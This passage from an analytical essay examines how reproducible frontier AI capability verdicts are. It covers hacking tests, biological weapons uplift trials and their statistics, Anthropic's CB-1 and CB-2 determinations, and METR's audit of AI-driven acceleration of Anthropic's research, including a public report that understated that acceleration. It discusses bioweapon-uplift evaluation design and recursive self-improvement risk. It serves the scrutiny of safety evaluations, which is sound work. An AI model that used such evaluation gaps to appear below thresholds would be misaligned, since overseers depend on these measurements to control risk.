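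So Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests cannot show a model to be incapable without qualification, but their objection is weaker against a claim about an attacker of modest means using a model on the developer's servers for the next few months. AISI itself published a template in November 2024 for arguing, as part of a safety case, that a system lacks offensive hacking capabilities. To defend a claim that a model is below the threshold using The Last Ones, an evaluator would need a few hundred failed runs at the attacker's full token limit, with a harness at least as good as the attacker's, and a reason to think that this network resembles the ones at risk. AISI recorded only five or ten failures for the older models, which is far too few.

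## Biological weapons thresholds and trials with human participants

AISI can let a model carry a simulated network attack through to the end, but nobody can run a biological attack as a test. The biological thresholds also depend on people, because a model crosses one by enabling them to do what they could not have done without it. Developers therefore combine written tests, expert judgement and uplift trials, in which one group attempts a task with a model's help and another attempts it without. Uplift trials are the most direct of these methods and the hardest to repeat exactly, because a second team has to recruit new participants.

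### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's High level in biology covers models able to "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", as Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, quotes the company. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model, the company defines them roughly as follows:

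- CB-1: the model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- CB-2: the model can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons of this kind. With its help, a well-resourced team could complete the whole project without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

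The High and CB-1 thresholds concern novices and known weapons, while CB-2 concerns capable teams and new weapons. None of the definitions contains a number, so two evaluators with identical test results could disagree about whether a model meets them.

Anthropic also reworded CB-2 in 2026 and calls the change a clarification. The earlier version described help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 without its safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers, which sounds closer to the earlier description than to replacing a world-leading specialist. Someone who applied the earlier wording to the same evidence might therefore reach the opposite conclusion.

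The main verdicts so far are these:

| Date | Model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Cannot rule out the forerunner of CB-1 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as CB-1; CB-2 not crossed |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as CB-1; CB-2 not crossed |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have shown that a model is above the novice threshold. When OpenAI designated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It made the designation as a precaution, not because the model scored above a published cut-off. Anthropic did publish a cut-off for an uplift trial, one of the tests behind its Opus 4 verdict.

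### How an uplift trial works

A typical trial has five steps:

1. The organisers recruit people who resemble the ones in the threshold. For High or CB-1 these are novices, and for CB-2 they are experts.
2. They assign the participants to groups at random. If people could choose, the keener or more skilled ones might all pick the same group.
3. The control group gets the internet only. The other group gets the internet and a model, usually with its safeguards removed, because the threshold is about what the model can do rather than what it will agree to do.
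4. Everyone works on the same task for the same time. Graders then score the results against a rubric, a list of what earns marks, ideally without knowing who had the model.
5. The organisers divide the average score of the group with the model by the average score of the control group. The result is the uplift ratio, so 40% against 20% is an uplift of 2.

The ratio depends heavily on the control group's score. A gain from 20% to 40% gives a ratio of 2, but an equal gain from 50% to 70% gives only 1.4. If the control group scores 25% and the maximum score is 100%, the ratio cannot exceed 4.

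The ratio between the groups' scores also depends on the rubric. Suppose the control group averages 25 marks out of 100 and the group with the model averages 63, a ratio of about 2.5. If 20 of those marks were for routine steps that everybody completed, the same work would score 5 and 43 under a stricter rubric that left those steps out, a ratio of 8.6. A second team that writes its own rubric therefore can't expect a similar ratio, even if the model helps just as much.

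### The trial for Claude Opus 4

In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Two recruitment firms supplied the participants and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The scores below come from *Claude 4*, an online primer that summarises Anthropic's report, except for the Sonnet 4 score, which is calculated from its ratio. Claude Sonnet 4 is a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time.

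| Group | Average score | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered a ratio of 2.8 or less acceptable and said that 5 or more would mean "significant additional risk". Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%. No model could have reached the upper cut-off unless scores could exceed 100%. Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the rubric, and Ho and Berg could not tell where the cut-offs came from. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting such details.

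On the published cut-off alone, Opus 4 was in the acceptable range. Anthropic decided that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger, which was a sensible way to treat such a small trial. The notation "± 13%" can mean three different things, and the ratio is very uncertain on all of them. The last column assumes that the true ratio is exactly 2.53:

| Meaning of ± 13% | Rough 95% interval for the ratio | Chance that an identical trial gives more than 2.8 |
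|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores, nine people per group | 1.8 to 3.6 | 29% |
| 95% interval for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 36% |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 | 43% |

Every interval includes 2.8, so the interval rule from the invented hacking evaluation would also give "cannot rule out". Even on the narrowest reading, a team would need about 190 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that a true ratio of 2.53 is below 2.8.

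The meaning of "±" matters more for Sonnet 4, because Anthropic judged it to be below the threshold and released it under ordinary safeguards. If the scores in the Sonnet 4 group were about as spread out as in the others, the upper end of its interval is 2.5 under the first meaning and 3.1 under the second. The trial supports Anthropic's judgment only under the first meaning.

Besides the trial, Anthropic's evidence included expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, and a range of written and computer-based tests (*System card*, 2025). Some of this evidence pointed the other way. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding that red-teamers saw substantially more risk from Opus 4 in parts of the process, but that both models made "critical errors" that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic published no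 rule for combining these results.

### Two readings of the 2025 evidence

In a June 2025 review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg examined the biological evaluations of eight developers. About 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's were automatically scored benchmarks. Outsiders can see what most of these benchmarks measure, but models had already matched or passed human experts on nearly all of them. Ho and Berg found the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) the most informative. Its questions cover troubleshooting laboratory work, and expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

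Ho and Berg argued that a poor score on written tests would be good evidence that a model adds little danger, but that a good score is ambiguous. Making a weapon also takes manual skill, equipment and money, which written questions hardly test. For most other evaluations, developers published too little for anyone to interpret the results. Ho and Berg concluded that the evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons is not strong. They thought it made the danger plausible, however, so Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions.

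Stein-Perlman reviewed many of the same reports and mostly could not find an explanation of how the results led to the verdict. OpenAI said in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of the High level. Its o3 model did well on one biological test that OpenAI called nearly saturated, and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 just below the level, or what result would have changed that verdict. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe. Stein-Perlman also called the cut-off in the uplift trial absurd.

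He also argues that the companies underestimate their models, partly because of how they count attempts. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, allowing one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score allowing several attempts and got about 0.72.

A "cannot rule out" verdict is easy to reproduce on Ho and Berg's reading, since they reached it from Anthropic's published results without testing anything themselves. The same reasoning would also give that verdict for many other models. Ho and Berg consider OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but OpenAI kept its models of that spring below its High threshold. Agreement on "cannot rule out" is therefore weak evidence about the particular model.

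On Stein-Perlman's reading, a second team could reproduce every score and still not know which verdict should follow. To make the verdict reproducible, the developer would have to state beforehand which results would rule out the danger. This objection is strongest against verdicts that a model is below the threshold, such as those for o3 and Sonnet 4. A developer can justify a precaution by showing that the danger remains plausible, as Ho and Berg say, even if it can't explain exactly how it weighed the tests.

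The lack of a rule matters more when a developer wants to lift a precaution, an option Anthropic left open for Opus 4. Nobody outside the company could predict which tests would be enough to justify lifting it, or check afterwards that Anthropic had applied its original standard.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Ho and Berg expected that only trials with physical laboratory work could answer sceptics who stress manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and about four in five were undergraduates.

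Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used materials that don't cause disease and kept the tasks separate so that nobody would make anything dangerous. Participants received goals but no instructions for reaching them.

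All participants first took a four-hour course on using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The statistician's program used random numbers from a public source at a time fixed beforehand, so outsiders can check that nobody tampered with the assignment. Two couriers collected the samples and shuffled the two groups' samples together, and the people who measured them didn't know whose they were.

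Hong and colleagues had chosen the main outcome in advance, which was completing the middle three tasks:

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell task alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The group with models did slightly worse on the core sequence. The ratio of its completion rate to the control group's was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result fits anything from a large harm to a substantial benefit. Only nine people completed the sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the group with models would succeed. At the control group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

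After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. This analysis estimates that access to AI models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that access helps at all is 85.5%. The analysis gains precision by assuming that the effects on different tasks are similar, which is reasonable but hard to check with five tasks. Other versions of the analysis gave similar overall estimates.

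The group with models also made more partial progress. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, that group had the higher completion rate on 21. It also finished the cell task about six days sooner on average. These differences would not have appeared if the trial had recorded only final success.

The participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Forty percent of those with access never uploaded an image, although much laboratory work involves judging how something looks. Heavier users did no better on the cell task, and on the DNA task the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A trial for a threshold about novices should include the effects of poor model use, but novices with more practice might do better.

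Outsiders can check far more of this trial than of Anthropic's. Hong and colleagues published their plan, pass marks and analysis code, and anyone can recompute the main comparison from the four counts in the first row of the table. They also disclosed changes to the plan. For example, after the trial but before learning who was in which group, they lowered the pass mark for producing a virus to a fifth of its original value because they had given participants too little material.

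The trial would be difficult to rerun exactly. Participants with model access could use several models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and they gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those came out during the trial. A second team would have to obtain the same models and add the new ones on the same days of the trial, and its novices would have to choose among them in a similar way.

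### Comparing the trials

It is tempting to set the ratio of 1.42 beside Anthropic's 2.53 and conclude that the developer exaggerated. The two trials differed in nearly every respect:

| | Anthropic's Opus 4 trial | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 to 10 per group, from recruitment firms | 76 and 77, mostly undergraduates |
| Time allowed | Up to two days | Eight weeks |
| Task | A written plan for acquiring a weapon | Laboratory work with safe materials |
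| Models | One per group | Several, from three developers |
| What the ratio compares | Average marks for the plans | Chances of completing a task |

Participants in the laboratory trial could use Opus 4, but they could also use the other models. Both results could be right even if the models had been the same, because a model might greatly improve a novice's written plan while helping much less with laboratory work. The ratios also have different maximum possible values. On the cell task, 55.3% of the control group succeeded, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with a model had succeeded.

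The laboratory trial is therefore neither a reproduction of Anthropic's trial nor a failed attempt at one. In Gundersen's terms, it can corroborate, or fail to corroborate, the wider hypothesis that models help novices acquire dangerous laboratory skills. It is evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but its intervals still allow a substantial benefit, so it does not overturn the "cannot rule out" verdict on Opus 4. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

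They also provided the laboratory and supplies, so the trial did not test whether participants could obtain them. Real attackers would have to obtain both, which might prevent some attacks regardless of how well a model explains the biology. But a determined attacker could work for longer than eight weeks. The results also can't be applied to Mythos 5, a much more capable model that Anthropic released ten months after the trial ended.

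### The CB-2 verdicts of 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic was treating Mythos 5 as CB-1 by default and said it would need compelling evidence to do otherwise. This is at least part of a decision rule, because it determines the classification when the evidence is unclear. For some tests, Anthropic also published scores it considers notable, such as the expert average on the VCT, which Mythos 5 easily beat with 56%. But these scores don't determine the classification. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below both the notable score of 0.80 and its predecessor's 0.81. Anthropic attributed this to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earn points on the rubric, and did not consider it a real decline.

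CB-2 was the harder decision. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not cross this threshold but called the judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. The strongest evidence for crossing it came from an exercise in planning a defence of crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three specialists in plant disease and three generalist biologists each worked with an expert in using AI models and had 16 hours to produce a plan. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which suggests that the model had made up for the generalists' lack of expertise in plant disease.

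This is modest evidence because only six teams took part. If all the teams were equally good, generalists would by luck take the top two places one time in five. Every team had the model, so the exercise could not measure how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without the model, but nobody tested that estimate with a control group.

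Anthropic's uplift trials for Mythos 5 were small too. In the chemical trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet, so one unusually good or bad chemist in the internet-only group could shift the baseline considerably. In the biological trial, five teams of three people used the model, and Anthropic describes no internet-only group. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had at least one critical gap. Without a control group, the reported uplift is the participants' own impression of how much the model helped.

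Anthropic cited two main weaknesses as evidence that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold. The model rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new, and it showed poor strategic judgement, for example by carrying out plans despite noticing flaws in them. Anthropic added that models tend to do worse in real work than in tests, and that it could not check whether any of the designs would work.

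Anthropic gives no rule for weighing a strong result on one test against a weakness on another, and its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Version 3.0 of the company's policy, adopted in February 2026, places less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the report for an earlier model.

Anthropic also appears to have applied a different burden of proof to each threshold. It treats an unclear case as above CB-1, but it reported that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2 even though it described the model as near the border. Under the CB-1 default, the published evidence might well have led to "cannot rule out". The practical difference was smaller than this suggests, because Anthropic added new filters to Fable 5, the public version, that pass advanced biology requests to an older model.

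Anthropic reached the same two verdicts for Claude Opus 5 in July, noting that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 too and applied the same protections as for Opus 5. A verdict based on comparison with an earlier model depends on the earlier verdict being sound, so an error about Mythos 5 could carry over to its successors.

In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers checked one CB-2 verdict against the public evidence. They agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1, a later version, is unlikely to cross the threshold, but they criticised the evidence. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimated that, on one automated biology task, people had 2 to 10 times the resources Anthropic allowed the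 model, which could make the model look weaker than it is.

Their agreement shows that someone outside Anthropic can reach the same verdict from the published evidence. But they worked from Anthropic's summary of the tests, so they would have missed any grading errors and any important results the company left out. They found no sign that a third party had examined the unpublished evidence on chemical and biological risk, and recommended that one do so.

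## METR's check of Anthropic's claim about AI-driven research speed

The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 had only Anthropic's summary of its biological and chemical tests. METR had far more access when it checked a different threshold, which concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, close to the figure in Anthropic's private documents. But Anthropic had told the public in August that the speed-up was still less than twofold, while METR thought the company might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July.

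METR warns that if AI systems speed up AI development considerably, extreme and risky capabilities could emerge suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them. The warning appears in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of the report's opening.

A threshold for research speed applies to a whole company over a period of time, including its staff, computers and methods. Nobody can rerun Anthropic's past year, so a second team can only reanalyse the records. By contrast, a threshold for hacking or biology applies to a model, which a second team can test again as long as the developer keeps it.

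### What "twice as fast" leaves open

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research, and the company measures itself against a factor of two. Like the 50% cut-off in the invented hacking evaluation, this is a specific number, but to apply it people have to agree on what has doubled, compared with what, for what reason and for how long.

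A company could truthfully report a large gain in its researchers' productivity and a much smaller gain in how fast its models improve, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose a project takes four weeks of work and four weeks of waiting. If AI makes the work 12 times as fast but the wait stays the same, the project takes about 4.3 weeks instead of eight, so it finishes only about 1.8 times as fast.

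A company's rate of progress can be compared with its past rate or with the rate it would have today without AI. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20, but would gain 14 without AI because the company has also hired more researchers. Progress is twice as fast as before, but only about 1.4 times as fast as it would be without AI. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August statement uses the comparison with no AI. METR's main estimate uses the comparison with the past, so applying that estimate to a threshold about AI's effect requires first working out how much of the change AI caused.

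The choice of past period also matters, since a slow baseline makes later progress look like a larger acceleration. METR's overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. On benchmarks, METR wrote that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Some news reports shortened these comparisons to "twice as fast as a year earlier", which leaves out the baseline periods METR used.

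Finally, the faster pace has to last. One unusually good model can make the pace appear to double for a few months, but a company that waits for several years of data will get its warning late. A rule therefore needs a minimum number of months.

### From a staff survey to a factor of two

Anthropic's evidence on this subject changed substantially during 2026. Its February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A survey that small gives only a rough estimate. If half of 16 people answer yes to a question, the 95% interval for the share in a larger group of similar people runs from 28% to 72%.

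METR (2026) reviewed the February report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Besides the small sample, METR criticised the wording and coarseness of the survey questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it alone. A survey about whether a model can replace a researcher would not detect such a speedup.

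The August report did address partial speed-ups, saying that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems and that research was significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic also wrote a private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

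METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording accurately stated the best estimate, but readers could not tell whether that estimate was 1.97 or 1.3. The wording also left out that Anthropic itself found an acceleration of two or more plausible.

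In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But they show that an outsider can reproduce the report's conclusion about risk and still doubt its conclusion about the threshold. METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

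Anthropic published two more estimates before METR finished. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) The Opus 5.5 estimate is a lower bound, equally compatible with a speed-up of 1.6 or 2.5, so it can't by itself support a claim that the speed-up is below two.

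### What METR saw

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

Thezvi reproduces METR's summary of the records it could see. The most relevant were these:

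- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts that agents spent on them
- the history of improvements in training methods and in the efficient use of computers and data
- training computation, broken down by area of work
- staff numbers, and which people the company credited with which advances
- code output and spending on AI agents over time
- internal surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them

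Anthropic withheld information in a few cases because it was too sensitive, and the interviews avoided some topics for the same reason. METR worked most closely with the two Anthropic researchers it believed knew the most about measuring the speed-up. This probably prevented many misunderstandings, but it also meant that the people who explained the data to METR were the ones whose analysis METR was checking.

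According to thezvi, the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The team's reasons for doubt, reprinted by Uncutnews.ch, were that AI research has diminishing returns and depends heavily on growing computation, so a clear acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. By the end, most of the METR staff on the project thought a doubling was likely, though some still disagreed. Their change of mind is some evidence, since they were not trying to confirm what they already believed, but its strength depends on the data that persuaded them, most of which outsiders cannot see.

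### How the index gives 1.9

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. A simple average would not work, because old and new models have rarely taken the same tests, and a score of 80% on an easy test means less than 40% on a hard one. The Epoch index instead assumes that each model has an ability and each benchmark has a difficulty, and that a model's expected score follows

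expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* describes how sharply scores rise with ability. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. A program finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that fit all the recorded scores best. Two models that have no test in common can then be compared, as long as other models link their tests. Anthropic's version adds the company's own benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

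METR measured acceleration by dividing the scores' growth rate after October 2025 by their growth rate before it. It estimated an acceleration of 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. For example, the acceleration would be 1.9 if a company's models gained 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards.

Small changes to the baseline matter a lot near the threshold. In the invented example, a baseline of 9.5 points a year instead of 10 would raise the result from 1.9 to 2, and a baseline of 12 would lower it to about 1.6. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR acknowledged Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent growth look larger.

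Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it tried other ways of doing the analysis. That range is wider than the 95% interval, so the choice of method contributes at least as much uncertainty as chance does. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It offered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may be understated, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first would mean that some of the acceleration never happened, while the acceleration could be real under the second.

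METR's overall judgement of "around twice" therefore reflects not only the index but also the interviews, the surveys and the evidence that Anthropic later removed from the public report. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. These limits are the team's opinion, whereas the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 comes from a statistical calculation.

### Why unreleased models raised the estimate

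The Haiku 5.5 card reported 1.7 and METR reported 1.9 for essentially the same measure. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes the difference to its inclusion of newer models that Anthropic had not released.

The Indian Express lists three recent Anthropic models under the codenames METR used. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. These models come at the end of the period, where each point has the most influence on the slope of a trend line. For example, suppose a company's score was 100 in October 2025 and its best released model, from June 2026, scored 111, which is growth of 16.5 points a year. If an unreleased model scored 119 in October 2026, growth was actually 19 points a year. With a baseline of 10 points a year, outsiders would calculate an acceleration of 1.65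 and the company would calculate 1.9, and both would be correct for the scores they had.

Outsiders who use only released models will therefore tend to notice a rise in speed later than the developer. thezvi notes that, from those models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks the internal models rule that argument out.

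The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with METR's interval, so it does not prove that Anthropic's card was wrong. But a measurement for a threshold on research speed should include the unreleased models, because the company's researchers are already using them. An estimate from released models describes the company as it was slightly earlier.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

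Training computation was the most obvious rival explanation, because developers have increased it for years and more of it generally makes better models. But it could explain an acceleration only if its growth had sped up, and METR is confident that this did not happen at Anthropic.

That still leaves new ideas, more staff and better data as possible causes, along with AI. One of METR's main conclusions was that AI probably caused more than half of the current acceleration. Its more specific guess of about 80%, which both Infobae and Bot Mutiny report, is highly uncertain. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

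The public evidence on AI's contribution includes reports from Anthropic staff. Those using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. They came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and people gave them little thought. A large gain in personal productivity also does not necessarily speed up improvement of the company's models by the same amount, as in the example of the eight-week project.

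In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) used the amount of code merged to try to avoid relying on opinions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old code, and applied several standard economic models of how coding contributes to research. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output.

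The assumption about code quality is doubtful, since AI can easily write longer code than a person would. If half of the new code were padding, the gain in useful code would be fourfold rather than eightfold. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. Even if he is right, he has measured researchers' output, and doubling that is a weaker result than doubling the models' progress.

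In interviews, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far, though METR saw signs that those would soon matter more. A threshold based on speed covers both kinds of contribution, so the company could reach a twofold speedup through assistance alone, with people still directing the work.

### The verdict under different rules

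Since METR compared Anthropic with its own past, the part of the speed-up that AI caused has to be worked out separately. The following calculation is only an illustration. Let *g* be the overall acceleration and *s* the share of the increase that is due to AI. The acceleration attributable to AI is then

1 + s(g − 1)

With *g* at 1.9, the increase over the old pace is 0.9. Eighty percent of that is 0.72, which gives 1.72. The table shows the result for other values that METR considered possible, and for a lower AI share:

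| Overall acceleration | Where the figure comes from | 80% due to AI | 50% due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's judgement | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| 1.5 | Low end of the 95% interval | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 1.9 | Best estimate on the index | 1.7 | 1.45 |
| 2.0 | METR's overall judgement | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 2.8 | High end of the 95% interval | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 3.0 | High end of METR's judgement | 2.6 | 2.0 |

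If AI causes 80% of the increase, the overall acceleration must reach 2.25 for AI's part to reach two. An overall acceleration of exactly 1.9 would be too low even if AI caused the entire increase.

Several decision rules now give different verdicts from the same evidence:

| Rule | Figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Use the best estimate of overall acceleration | 1.9 | Below |
| Use METR's overall judgement | About 2 | On the line |
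| Use the best estimate of AI's part | 1.7 | Below |
| Require the whole interval to be on one side | 1.5 to 2.8, or 1.4 to 2.4 for AI's part | Cannot rule out |
| Treat the threshold as crossed unless the evidence rules it out | The same intervals | Crossed, as a precaution |

If METR's interval is treated as a range of beliefs about the true value, with the longer tail on the upper side, there is roughly a 40% chance that the overall acceleration exceeds 2 and a 20% chance that it exceeds 2.25, which would mean AI alone has already doubled the pace. AI's contribution is therefore probably below the threshold, at least as measured by the index, but a 20% chance that it is above is not negligible when the threshold is meant as an early warning.

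Anthropic treats a model as having reached its CB-1 level for biological and chemical weapons unless it has compelling evidence otherwise. Under the same default, it would have had to treat the research threshold as crossed in August, because it called a factor above two plausible in its private report. Anthropic instead based its public wording in August on its best estimate.

Every row of the illustrative calculation also has a weakness, because the 1.9 covers the whole year since October 2025 while the 80% describes only the end of it. AI's share was probably lower in late 2025, so its average contribution over the year may have been less than the table shows, and its contribution in October 2026 may have been greater if progress was still speeding up. A rule that requires the faster pace to last a full year could therefore give "below" when a rule about the current month gives "above".

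The numbers change again if Anthropic is compared with a company that has no AI, as Anthropic did in August. Without AI's part of the increase, Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.18 times the old pace. Its actual pace is 1.9 times the old one, so the ratio between the two is 1.6. That assumes AI contributed nothing in the baseline period, which is unlikely, since people were already using it to write code in 2024 and 2025. If AI had supplied a fifth of the old pace, Anthropic's present pace without AI would be 0.98 times the old one, and the ratio would be 1.94. If AI had supplied 23%, the ratio would be 2. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold could therefore depend on how useful AI was in the baseline period, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

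### Three readings of METR's findings

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work. Based on their report and Anthropic's policy, she thinks Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, as quoted by thezvi. This is apparently what METR calls the early warning threshold. Her view does not follow from the 1.9 and 80% figures alone. It is easiest to defend if the overall judgement of about two is given more weight than the index, and if AI's share is near the top of the range METR considers possible.

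METR as an organisation was more cautious. It said only that a crossing by mid-July was plausible, and gave reasons why its estimate of the acceleration could be wrong in either direction. Uncutnews.ch reprints them:

| METR's estimate may be too high because | METR's estimate may be too low because |
|---|---|
| Causes other than AI may have contributed more to Anthropic's progress | Some growth rates seem to have risen further recently |
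| The index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check | Further automation of research could speed progress up again |
| Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow | The index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects |

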